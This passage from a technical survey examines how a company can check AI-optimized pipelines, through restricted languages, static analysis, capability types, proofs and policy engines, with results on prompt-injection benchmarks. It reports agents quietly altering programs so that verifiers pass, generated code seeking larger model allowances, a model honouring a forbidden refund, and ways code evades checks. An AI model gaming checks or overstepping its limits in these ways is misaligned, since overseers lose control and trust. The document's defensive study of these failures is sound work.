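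An upper bound on calls sometimes rules out a candidate that would stay within the limit. Suppose two branches each make five calls and can never both run, because one handles questions in English and the other handles the rest. If the optimizer writes them as two separate conditions in sequence, the upper bound is ten calls, although no run makes more than five of them. *Agentproof* (2026), which checks pipeline graphs, has the same limitation because it explores paths that could never occur. It also states that its guarantees no longer hold if a framework changes the graph during a run and nobody checks it again.

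### The prompt as free text

A schema's main weakness is that it can't interpret a prompt. It can require a prompt to be a string of at most 500 characters, but the string's meaning depends on the model that processes it.

A candidate could have six model calls in a fixed sequence with no branches. Under the first prompt, the model sets its own subgoals and lists them. Under each of the next four, it reads the list, carries out whichever subgoal now seems most useful, and updates the list. Under the last, it gives the final answer. The candidate obeys limit 5 because no model output determines which step in the graph runs next. But the model chooses what each middle step does while the pipeline is running, so the company can't tell in advance what the pipeline will do, which was its reason for writing limit 5.

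An optimizer could reach such a design without trying to evade anything. The optimizer prompts in both AFlow and MermaidFlow recommend "selfAsk", a technique in which the model poses and answers its own follow-up questions. The graph still limits what the six-call candidate can do. The candidate's text has no effect outside the steps that the interpreter runs, so it can't make a ninth call or open a network connection.

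That protection disappears if an operator executes text as code. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reuses AFlow's operator list, which includes Programmer, an operator that "generates and executes Python code". Programmer writes the code only after a customer asks a question, so validating the form can't show whether the code will read other files. To keep limit 3, the company must leave this operator out or confine the code when it runs.

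Formal proofs about the graph don't solve the problem either. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies pipelines on the assumption that, given an input that meets its specification, a model step can produce an output that does too. If a prompt directs the model to do something else, the assumption may be false, and the proof then no longer applies to the real pipeline.

Fixed prompts are the most thorough remedy. The company writes a set of prompts, and the optimizer can only choose among them. This can sacrifice a lot of accuracy. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) optimized only the prompts of a fixed four-step pipeline built on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 64.9% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, and by about 14 points on HoVeR, a fact-checking task. The company might lose less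 accuracy, because these gains were measured against unoptimized starting prompts and a skilled person could write better ones. It could also let the optimizer suggest prompts and have someone read each one before adding it to the set, though this would slow the search.

Templates are a compromise in which the company writes most of the prompt and leaves slots for the optimizer to fill, such as a tone from a list of four or a maximum answer length. If every slot has listed values, a template is as safe as a set of fixed prompts and offers more variety. A free-text slot again lets the optimizer write instructions the company hasn't permitted. A tight length limit doesn't help much, since such an instruction can be as short as "set your own subgoals".

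Typed outputs restrict what one model call can pass to the next. If a step must return "billing", "delivery" or "other", it can't pass on a list of subgoals. *SPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to plans that agents write in JSON. Its language bans arbitrary computation in conditions and bans expressions in tool inputs, so a checker can trace where information flows without running the plan. But an answer to a customer must be free text, and so must the drafts that the vote compares. Typed outputs also don't affect what the model does within a single call.

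Moving decisions out of prompts and into the graph can improve results as well as control. Xu and colleagues converted written procedures into pipelines with explicit branches and named intermediate results, leaving the work inside each step as free text. In one example, a procedure sends patients with a high risk score or recent acute treatment to complex care, and a model working from the text might read "or" as "and". Across 488 problems from 11 procedures, the share solved was 28 percentage points higher with the pipelines than with the original text. This supports putting branches in the graph wherever the limits permit them, although the system also broke difficult steps into smaller ones, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

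### What a narrow language gives up

The objection to restricted languages is that their designers can't foresee every good design. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, argues that an agent with fixed operators can perform only the actions its designers anticipated. In *JudgeFlow*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that graphs without cycles are easier to optimize but represent loops and branches poorly. Their system builds pipelines from sequence, loop and condition blocks. It solved 58.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 55.4% for MermaidFlow. The blocks may not explain the gain, because the system also uses a model to identify which block caused each failure.

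Restricting AFlow to Custom and Python, without its other ready-made operators, lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, slightly from 93.5% to 93.1%. Under this restriction, the optimizer produced a form of voting without a ready-made operator for it.

Supporters of narrow languages reply that an open space is full of candidates that don't work. Yue and colleagues warn that search becomes prohibitively expensive when most candidates are invalid or incoherent. With GPT-4o-mini as the optimizer, MermaidFlow produced working code more than 90% of the time, against about 50% for AFlow. It also scored 2.1 points higher on average across four benchmarks. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested open code search on four datasets. The new pipelines became cheaper per correct answer than hand-written ones on only two of the datasets,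 and only after more than 15,000 questions. The search method was partly responsible, since the optimizer did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none.

The advantage in working code seems to depend on a weak optimizer. When Fang and Wang ran AFlow with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a reading-comprehension task, only about 3% to 5% of attempts failed. The tasks differ, so this isn't an exact comparison with the 50% figure, but the gap is too large to ignore. The scores show a similar pattern. All the pipelines below ran on GPT-4o-mini, and only the optimizer and the language changed:

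| Optimizer | Language | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AFlow (Python) | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MermaidFlow (typed graph) | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | AFlow (Python) | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | MermaidFlow (typed graph) | 93.8 | 93.1 |

The typed graph does better on both benchmarks with the weaker optimizer, but on only one with the stronger optimizer, where the other language leads on the second. The figures come from two teams that used different search methods, so small differences mean little, but nothing in them suggests that the narrow language helps or hurts a capable optimizer very much.

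A restricted workflow language makes pipelines easier to check, however good the optimizer is. For example, a program can count the calls in a graph with bounded loops whether GPT-4o-mini or a far stronger model wrote it. El and colleagues say that pipelines from open code search are hard to audit or control before deployment.

When the company counts the designs that a restricted language rules out, it should also leave out those that its limits already forbid. Calling the model until two answers agree breaks limits 2 and 5, so it doesn't matter that a language without open-ended loops can't express that design. The restriction matters when the language can't express a permitted design, such as the mathematics pipeline from Meta-Harness that used keywords to choose among four retrieval procedures. The company could add an operator that branches on keywords in the question, but it would have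 to anticipate the need or notice that the search had stalled without one. If it wants the optimizer to invent its own retrieval procedures, it will have to accept ordinary code and find a way to check that code.

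## Static analysis and proof for generated code

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can cover every question a customer might ask, not just the samples in a test, so the company can let the optimizer write ordinary programs and still reject bad ones before they run. No such analysis can be perfect, and the kind of mistake it makes depends on the method.

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program does rather than on its source code, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. All the company's limits on what a candidate may do at runtime are of this kind.

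The argument is short enough to give for limit 2, which allows eight model calls per question. Suppose the company had a perfect checker for this limit. Take any program `q` that makes no model calls, and put it inside a candidate:

```
def answer(question):
    q()
    for i in range(9):
        call_model(question)
```

If `q` finishes, the candidate makes nine calls and breaks the limit. If `q` runs forever, the candidate makes no calls and complies. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether `q` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every `q`, so the perfect checker can't exist.

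A timeout doesn't help much. If the company stops every run after 60 seconds, somebody could in principle try every question with every reply the model might give, but there are far too many combinations.

Any real checker must therefore reject some good candidates, accept some bad ones, or sometimes fail to answer. A company that wants a sound check can treat "no answer" as a rejection, so that the only errors are rejections of good candidates. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) write in *Static Program Analysis* that analysis has to approximate, but with the right approximations it can check all possible executions.

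The theorem concerns all programs at once, and a particular program can still be easy to check, such as a candidate with two model calls and no loops. The company can require all candidates to be easy to check, for example by rejecting every loop without a fixed maximum number of iterations. If such a rule rejects a good candidate, the optimizer can usually rewrite it in a form that passes, so a false rejection often means one more attempt rather than the loss of the idea.

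### Text, trees, types and proofs

The crudest way to enforce the ban on network access in limit 3 is to search the candidate's text for words such as "socket" or "http". This check rejects a harmless candidate that contains the comment "no http needed here" and misses a harmful one that assembles the word "socket" from two shorter strings.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to add annotations to a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, so that the verifier could prove the program correct. The agents sometimes made the proof easier by quietly changing the program itself, such as the starting value of a variable. A comparison of syntax trees caught these edits, which string-based checkers had missed.

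A parser turns code into a syntax tree, with a node for each import, call, loop and so on. A rule such as "no imports except `math` and `json`" applies to these nodes, so comments and spacing don't affect it. But Python code can use reflection to look up a function by a name it computes while running, so the tree may not show every function the candidate calls. To make the check sound, the company has to ban reflection and permit only constructs it has considered, which moves it back towards a restricted language.

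A type checker determines what kind of value each expression can produce and whether each operation fits the values it receives. It checks every branch, even those that never run, so a candidate with a forbidden call in dead code fails. A formal proof can cover far more properties than types usually do, such as "every reply is shorter than the passage it quotes", but somebody has to find the proof.

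| Method | How a bad candidate can pass | Why a good candidate can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | It builds the forbidden word from pieces | A comment contains the forbidden word |
| Syntax-tree rules | It uses reflection, if the rules allow it | It uses a banned construct harmlessly |
| Type checking | The type system or a trusted library has a gap | It contains a forbidden call that never runs |
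| Proof | The specification or an assumption is wrong | Nobody finds a proof in time |

Moving down the table, bad candidates need rarer and rarer flaws to get through, while the company has more to build.

### Capabilities recorded in types

In an ordinary type system, a function's type specifies that it takes a string and returns a number, but not whether it also sends the string to a server. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use a version of Scala 3 whose types include this information. When an AI agent writes code to carry out a request, their system, TACIT, compiles the code under strict rules before running it. The company could check candidate pipelines in the same way.

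The approach relies on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable value, such as a file handle or a network connection, that code must hold to use a resource. A program without a file's handle can't write to that file.

Scala's compiler then records in each function's type which capabilities the function may use:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)       type: String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase    type: String -> String
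```

The first function writes text to the file `f`, so `f` appears in braces. (`Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest.) The second only converts text to capitals. It uses no capabilities, so it has no braces and is called pure. If part of the program requires a pure function and the candidate supplies one that uses `f`, the program doesn't compile. The braces list everything a function might use, so a function that writes to `f` only in a branch that never runs still counts as using it. The check therefore rejects some good programs, as any sound check must by Rice's theorem.

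Types also control how long a capability lasts. In TACIT, code requests access to one folder and receives a file-system capability inside a block. The capability can't leave the block because the type of the block's result can't refer to it. In one of the team's test runs, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block, and the compiler rejected the code.

This protection fails if code can hide a capability from the compiler, as full Scala allows. For example, a type cast can present an impure function as pure. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that bans unchecked casts, reflection, and the annotations and library features that switch checks off. Safe mode also tracks missing values and changes to variables, and it lets code use global objects only if they are safe themselves.

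For the company, the candidate would receive two capabilities: a read-only handle for the document store and a client for the two approved models. It couldn't open its own network connection, which covers that part of limit 3, or construct a second client with other models, which covers limit 1. The generated code in the STOP experiments that tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance would not compile. Because the types track changes to variables, they can also stop a candidate from saving text for the next question, but type checking can't verify that the model service itself doesn't retain text.

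The type isn't enough to enforce Limit 2, because it shows that a function uses the model client but not how often. The company would still need a bound on loops or a counter that runs with the candidate.

TACIT also does some of its checks at run time. Type checking confirms that code holds a handle for a folder, and the library rejects a path outside that folder when the code requests it.

The guarantee depends on several parts that this process does not check: the Scala compiler, the runtime, and a library of roughly 1,000 lines between the agent's code and the outside world. Programmers can also mark a library module as safe when it uses forbidden features harmlessly, and the module's safety then depends on their judgment. If the agent's code is allowed to start other programs, those programs run outside the type system, so Odersky and colleagues recommend combining TACIT with a sandbox.

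### Two permitted steps that leak together

The limits so far concern which resources a candidate can use, but some harms come from combining permitted uses. Suppose the company relaxes limit 3 so that candidates can query a courier's website about late parcels. One approved step reads a customer's complaint from the document store, and another sends a query to the courier. A candidate combines them by sending the text of the complaint as the query, so the courier receives the customer's name, address and grievance.

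The leak occurs when text read from the store reaches the step that contacts the courier. A reviewer who approves each step separately finds nothing wrong, and a sandbox doesn't stop the leak because it permits both steps. Information-flow control sets rules for where data may travel, and TACIT enforces them with types.

The library returns private text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can't take the text out. It can only hand the wrapper a function, through an operation called `map`, and `map` accepts only pure functions. The result comes back wrapped too. The candidate might try the following:

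```
courier.search(complaint)                         rejected
complaint.map(text => courier.search(text))       rejected
complaint.map(text => saved = text)               rejected
complaint.map(text => text.length)                accepted
```

The first line fails because `search` takes ordinary text and `complaint` is wrapped. The second unwraps the text inside `map`, but the function now uses the courier capability, so its type is `String ->{courier} String`, and `map` requires `String -> String`. The third copies the text into an outside variable for later use, which a pure function may not do. The last line is fine because it computes the length of the complaint and the number stays wrapped.

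The compiler tracks the data through its types, however many steps separate the read from the query, so it doesn't need to determine what the candidate is for. The candidate can still send the customer's own question to the courier, because nobody wrapped the question.

Odersky and colleagues had to block some less obvious ways for code to leak secrets. Code can reveal a secret through an error, for instance by crashing only if the text contains a certain word, so TACIT turns errors into ordinary values that it can wrap like any others. TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing, where a function could take longer if the text contains the word and outside code could measure the delay.

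Private data must also be hidden from the model that writes the code, because that model is untrusted. When code prints a wrapped value, the user sees the text, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. A separate, trusted model can read the private text and summarize it, and the summary stays wrapped. An optimizer that reads execution traces raises the same problem, since the traces may contain customers' documents. Redacting them would protect customers but might slow the search, because the Meta-Harness optimizer gained a lot from reading traces.

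Wrapping would also catch the candidate described at the beginning, which quoted one customer's complaint in an answer to another. If complaint files are `Classified` and the function that sends the answer takes only ordinary text, no answer can contain anything from those files. This also keeps out harmless facts that appear only in complaints. If the company wants some of those facts in answers, trusted code has to select which ones to release.

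With one change, the same wrapper could enforce limit 5, that no model output decides which step runs next. The company would wrap every model reply and make the model client a capability. A candidate could then pass a wrapped draft to the next model call but couldn't branch on its contents, except inside a pure function, which can't call a model or search the store. (TACIT treats its own trusted model as pure, so code may call it inside `map`, and the company would have to change that.) For example, a candidate could use a drafted answer as the next search query, which limit 5 permits, but it couldn't decide whether to call the model again based on whether two answers disagree.

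Other systems track information while the program runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small language for agents in which every value carries a label that is checked at run time. A machine-checked theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that generate code and run it. Run-time checks can accept a program whose bad branch never runs, while a type checker would reject it. But a search may miss a violation until a customer's question triggers it.

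### How well TACIT worked

To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent reads. They added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be entitled to them. Each of two models ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them unwrapped.

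| Trials in which no secret leaked | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped, all 131 trials | 100% | 100% |
| Unwrapped, all 131 trials | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Unwrapped, the 11 malicious requests alone | 81.8% | 27.3% |

Without the wrapper, safety depended on the model. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in response to 8 of the 11 malicious requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 2. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. The case for the wrapper rests on its type rules, which cover all programs. The few trials mainly check that the implementation follows those rules.

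With wrapped secrets, Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, both more than without the wrapper. Claude's gain may be due to the setup, since the unprotected runs often exceeded their time or turn budget.

The team also ran AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests in areas such as banking and travel. Across two models and nearly 2,000 trials, one attack counted as successful. The agent had booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had praised another one, and the policy allowed it to quote reviews. On ordinary tasks, TACIT completed fewer than CaMeL, a system that tracks data at run time, in some tests and more in others. On office tasks with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% and CaMeL 81.4%. In the travel tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%.

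The agents performed about as well writing typed Scala with TACIT as they did making ordinary tool calls, even though models have seen little code with tracked capabilities. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, the three models tested scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. On a set of real software repairs, the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The compiler rejected at most 8% of the code snippets on τ²-bench, and agents usually fixed them in one or two tries.

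The agents in these experiments wrote short snippets for one request at a time. None optimized a whole pipeline under the type rules, and most pipeline optimizers write Python. According to Odersky and colleagues, Scala 3 is the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in types, and the feature is still experimental. A company that wants this check has to move its pipeline to Scala.

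### Checking code that a pipeline writes for itself

A check before deployment can't cover code that a pipeline requests only after a customer's question arrives, as with AFlow's Programmer operator. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares many of its authors with TACIT, moves the type check to that moment.

In this system, a program contains gaps written as `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is an instruction in plain language and `T` is the type of result the program needs. When execution reaches a gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks the code as if a programmer had written it there, so it can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available at that point. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

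The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a whole number. It writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns a sentence instead of a number. Python would subtract the 50 before the wrong result was detected. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's code, and questions needed 0.7 retries on average. On τ²-bench, the same model solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calling, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par. A weaker model scored 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calling, and on one group of tasks the compiler rejected 89% of its code. LACUNA's usefulness depends on how well the model writes Scala,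 although its safety does not.

On AgentDojo, 8 of about 1,900 injections also succeeded across two models. The type system prevents an attacker from giving the agent new capabilities, but not from causing it to misuse one that the task needs. If the code at a gap may send email, an injected instruction can still make it send the wrong email. The protection therefore depends on how narrowly the programmer limits the capabilities available at each gap.

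Zhao and colleagues caution more generally that "well-typed is not correct." Code with the right type can follow the wrong method, use the wrong permitted tool or return a plausible false answer. For example, a candidate that answers every question with "Please contact support" would satisfy all the company's type rules. The retry loop doesn't catch these errors, because it starts only when the code fails to compile.

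### Proof for all inputs

Proof can say more about what a program must do. SEVerA, the system by Banerjee and colleagues, uses the familiar optimization loop, but every program must come with a machine-checked proof. The search problem is

f* = arg max over f of (1/|D|) Σ R(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), subject to: for all x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

The first part, the soft objective, is the average score that R gives the program f over the examples xᵢ in the training set D, and the search tries to maximize it. The second part, the hard specification, requires f to produce an acceptable output for every valid input, whether or not that input is in the training set. Φ describes the valid inputs and Ψ the acceptable outputs. A program that violates the specification is ruled out however high its score.

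Proving this about a program that calls a language model seems hopeless, since nobody can prove what a model will write. SEVerA avoids the question by wrapping each model call. The optimizer gives the call a contract, a condition that its output must meet, and the wrapper works as follows:

1. It sends the prompt to the model and checks the output against the contract.
2. If the output passes, the wrapper returns it.
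3. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which conditions failed and asks again, up to five times in total in the experiments.
4. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback, an ordinary piece of code that the verifier has already proved to meet the contract.

Every output has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it meets the contract. This argument doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so it still holds after someone retrains the model. Contracts may not contain phrases like "for all", so a program can evaluate them on a single output.

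In the Dafny task, the contract requires the output to be the original program plus annotations. The fallback returns the original program unchanged, which is useless as an answer but guarantees that the program hasn't been altered.

The verifier then checks the whole candidate, treating each wrapped call as a black box that always meets its contract. In one of the paper's examples, the optimizer searches for a formula f(x) that is at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is 1 or more. It first proposed a·x + b, with small neural networks choosing a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected this because a and b could both be 0. The optimizer then proposed a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Since a is at least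 1, multiplying by it preserves both bounds.

The proof therefore holds for all permitted a and d, so the system could tune them freely. It settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, values that almost exactly match the hidden formula √(1.23x).

SEVerA had no violations on any of its test sets, and it also scored higher than earlier methods:

| Benchmark | SEVerA | Earlier method | Violations by the earlier method |
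|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (annotating programs) | 97.0% | 86.9% | 4.0% |
| DafnyBench (the same task) | 89.1% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic (mathematical expressions) | 66.0% | 44.7% | 2.1% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 53.6% | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 52.6% | 39.4% | 0.0% |

The zeros for SEVerA follow from the proof, so only the scores depend on the size of the test sets. Some of the sets are small, with at most 50 test problems for GSM-Symbolic and 40 for the airline. On GSM-Symbolic, about 13 of the 21 points of improvement came from extra training of the model and the rest from the search.

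Banerjee and colleagues also ran the same search without the hard specification. It scored 84.8% on HumanEvalDafny, and 5.1% of its outputs broke the rule. They argue that the specification improves the score by ruling out shortcuts, such as changing the program to make it provable, which pushes the optimizer towards methods that solve the task. The fallback accounts for little of the gain. It produced 5.1% of the final outputs on this benchmark, and SEVerA still led by 8.1 points when the team left those cases out.

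A specification can leave out things that matter. On GSM-Symbolic, the specification required only that the output be a well-formed expression, and a third of the well-formed expressions were wrong answers. The verifier also works under a time limit and rejects any program it can't verify in time. In 2 of 35 formula-finding problems, the search ended with no verified program.

For the company, a contract could require that a reply contain no name from the customer list except that of the person asking. The fallback would be a fixed sentence promising a call from a colleague. But each wrapper may try five times, so a candidate with two wrapped model calls could make ten calls on one question, which breaks limit 2. SEVerA doesn't check for this, and Banerjee and colleagues list limits on calls and tokens as future work.

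### When the optimizer has to supply the proof

SEVerA's division of labour is much older than language models. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee asked how an operating system could safely run untrusted code inside its kernel, the core that has access to everything. The next year, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula set out the general method, which requires the code's supplier to send a safety proof with it.

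The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that code may perform and the conditions for each. The producer writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient then computes a logical formula from the code, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code is safe. The recipient checks that the proof establishes the formula, and if it does, the code can run at full speed without further checks. Necula demonstrated this with a hand-optimized assembly routine that sums a list of numbers, and with filters for network traffic.

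The method works because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The recipient needs only a small, simple checker and doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the code is still safe.

An optimizer fits the part of the untrusted producer well. The company would write the policy and run the checker, and the optimizer would have to submit a proof with each candidate. Rice's theorem still applies, but its cost now falls on the optimizer, which must either find a proof or choose a design that is easier to prove. Its explanations and comments have no influence on the result. (An optimizer that looks for bugs in the checker is another matter.)

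Few programmers were willing to write such proofs by hand, but language models have begun to write them. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, developed a proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. People gave high-level guidance and had to help with the reasoning in surprisingly few cases. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on trusting the model. The proof covers a single, carefully defined transformation. A policy for a customer-service pipeline would be a different kind of target, partly because nobody has yet specified what the policy should say.

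### What the proof is about

SEVerA's guarantee, like any proof, depends on unproved assumptions. It assumes that the contracts for its library functions are correct and that the users' axioms, which state basic facts about those functions, are true. If two axioms contradict each other, the verifier can prove anything, including that an unsafe candidate is safe. The experiments ran a Python translation of each verified program, so the guarantee depends on Dafny's translator as well as its verifier.

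People can test these parts, reuse them across projects and repair them over time. The specification is harder to get right, because it is new for each task and no tool can compare it with what the company wants. Suppose the company writes limit 3 as "the candidate opens no network connection except through the model client", and the optimizer submits a candidate with a proof that it meets this limit. The candidate sets a client option that lets the model search the web before it replies, and the model enters the customer's question, including the order number, into a public search engine. The proof is still correct, because the candidate itself opened no forbidden connection.

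The company could add a clause that bans the option and use a stronger type for the client to enforce it in every later candidate, but only if somebody knows that the option exists. The contract about customers' names has the same limitation. A reply that mentions "the dentist on Mill Lane who complained in March" contains no name from the list, so it passes that check.

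## Policy checks and model reviewers

A policy check is a decision, made before a candidate runs, on whether to allow what it can do in a particular setting, with particular data and at a particular cost. A schema determines whether the candidate is well formed, and static analysis shows what its code can do, but the company may have good reason not to run it even when both are known. Suppose the candidate reads complaint files, which contain customers' names and addresses. Running it on invented complaints is harmless, but running the same code on real ones may be unacceptable.

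*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a system that adjusts medication doses automatically. A hospital might forbid this without human oversight, while a research lab might allow it.

Because what is permitted depends on circumstances, it helps to keep the rules out of the program. *Cedar* (2024) presents a policy language from Amazon Web Services in which developers write the rules separately and an evaluation engine applies them. A company using this approach can tighten a rule without changing any candidate, and the optimizer can't delete the rule while rewriting the code.

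### From a request to a list of permissions

Take candidate 31 in the company's search. It is the seven-call pipeline from earlier, with three drafts, a vote and a check that it may retry twice. The policy engine receives a list of everything the candidate wants to use:

| Request | Company's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| model-a and model-b | Both are approved | Accept |
| Up to 7 model calls per question | The maximum is 8 | Accept |
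| Read the manuals and the returns policy | Any candidate may read these | Accept |
| Read the complaint files | A person must approve personal data | Refer |
| Up to 6 cents per question | Accept up to 5 cents, refer up to 10, reject above 10 | Refer |

A single "reject" would end the matter. Here there is none, so the engine refers the candidate to a person. The search set has 200 questions, which puts the cost of a full evaluation at no more than $12. In live use, with 50,000 questions a month, the same candidate could cost $3,000 a month. The person approves the cost for the search only, refuses the complaint files, and issues these permissions:

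```
candidate:  31, on the search set only
models:     model-a, model-b
calls:      at most 7 per question
documents:  manuals, returns policy (read only)
cost:       at most 6 cents per question
```

A bare "yes" would leave it unclear what the person had approved and whether the approval also covered candidate 32, which the optimizer built from candidate 31. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change their own memories, skills and rules, supports recording an item's authority when the system stores it and checking that authority again at each use. The company's candidate 32 therefore needs its own approval request.

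The optimizer could leave something out of the request, by mistake or otherwise, so it is safer to derive the request from the candidate itself. An interpreter can read it from a form, and a compiler that tracks capabilities can read it from the types. The environment must also enforce the permissions by giving the candidate only what is on the list, so that an omission causes a crash instead of a violation.

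### Rules about a single request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a rule engine that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. In a slightly simplified version of this notation, the company could write:

```
allow  read_document when folder in ["manuals", "returns"]
forbid read_document when folder == "complaints"
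```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The second line therefore has no effect today, but it would protect the complaint files if somebody later allowed candidates to read every folder. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

Cedar also combines the two kinds of rule. It allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). If a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores it. Ignoring a "permit" rule is safe because fewer requests get through, but ignoring a "forbid" rule could let a bad request pass. The company is therefore better off with a few narrow permissions than with a broad one and a long list of exceptions.

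Software can also compare two policies across all possible requests. Progent does this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

holds for a proposed new policy P′. If it does, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. Progent needs this test because a language model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it during the task, when malicious text in an email might mislead it.

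The company could use the same comparison between candidates. If a person has approved a set of permissions for the search, a new candidate that uses one fewer model can go ahead at once, but a candidate that needs access to another folder has to wait for a decision.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

Some actions are acceptable only after others. A customer-service agent may look up an order, but only after it has established who is asking. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. One of its rules has roughly this content:

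```
before get_order_details(order_id):
    find_user_id_by_email has run and found a user
    the order exists and belongs to that user
```

Agent-C records every tool call and its result. When the model proposes another call, a solver determines whether the record would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, the call doesn't run, and the model has to propose a different one. Agent-C can intervene while an open-weight model is still writing the call, but it asks closed models for a new call.

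A rule about sequences could also stop the leak described earlier, in which a candidate sends a complaint to a courier's website. Once the candidate has read a complaint, the rule would block all courier queries until the next question. This is cruder than tracking the data through types, because it also blocks queries that contain only a parcel number. But it works for a pipeline in any language, as long as every tool call goes through the engine.

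Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of conversations that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, the first share rose from 83.7% to 100%. The 100% scores are a result of the design, because every call has to pass the check, and they measure only whether the agents obeyed the rules as written.

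In one test without Agent-C, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions explicitly forbade this. The formal version of the rule is one line that compares two payment methods.

### When a person decides

Rules in AgentSpec, a system by Wang and colleagues, have three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check and an action to take. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the action is to ask the user for confirmation. The rule identifies transfers that software shouldn't decide on alone, and the user decides whether they are acceptable.

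Referring cases to people works only if referrals are rare enough for them to read each one properly. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, 6% of Progent's policy changes went beyond existing permissions and needed approval. At that rate, a search with 60 candidates would produce about four referrals. A pipeline search may well produce more, because access to new data is an obvious way for a pipeline to answer more questions.

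Shi and colleagues also measured how much the approvals matter. Without protection, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. A fixed policy that a model wrote at the start cut this to 2.5%. The rate was 1.0% when the policy could change and every change was approved automatically, and 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Most of the protection therefore came from the narrow initial permissions. Shi and colleagues warn that a user who approves the wrong expansion can undo some of that protection.

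A pipeline search, unlike a live agent, has nobody waiting for an answer, so the company can set candidate 31 aside and evaluate others in the meantime. If no decision arrives, the candidate doesn't run.

The person also needs more than the optimizer's reason for the request. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after a failure, and a separate program decided which rules to keep. The program replayed the failed case and up to two cases that had gone well. Of the 383 rules it rejected after such replays, 211 (55%) improved the result on the failed case but made something else worse.

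Candidate 31 might request the complaint files because an earlier version failed a question about a late refund, and the files might fix that failure. The company could first run the candidate with invented complaints and show the person its results on the refund question and all the others.

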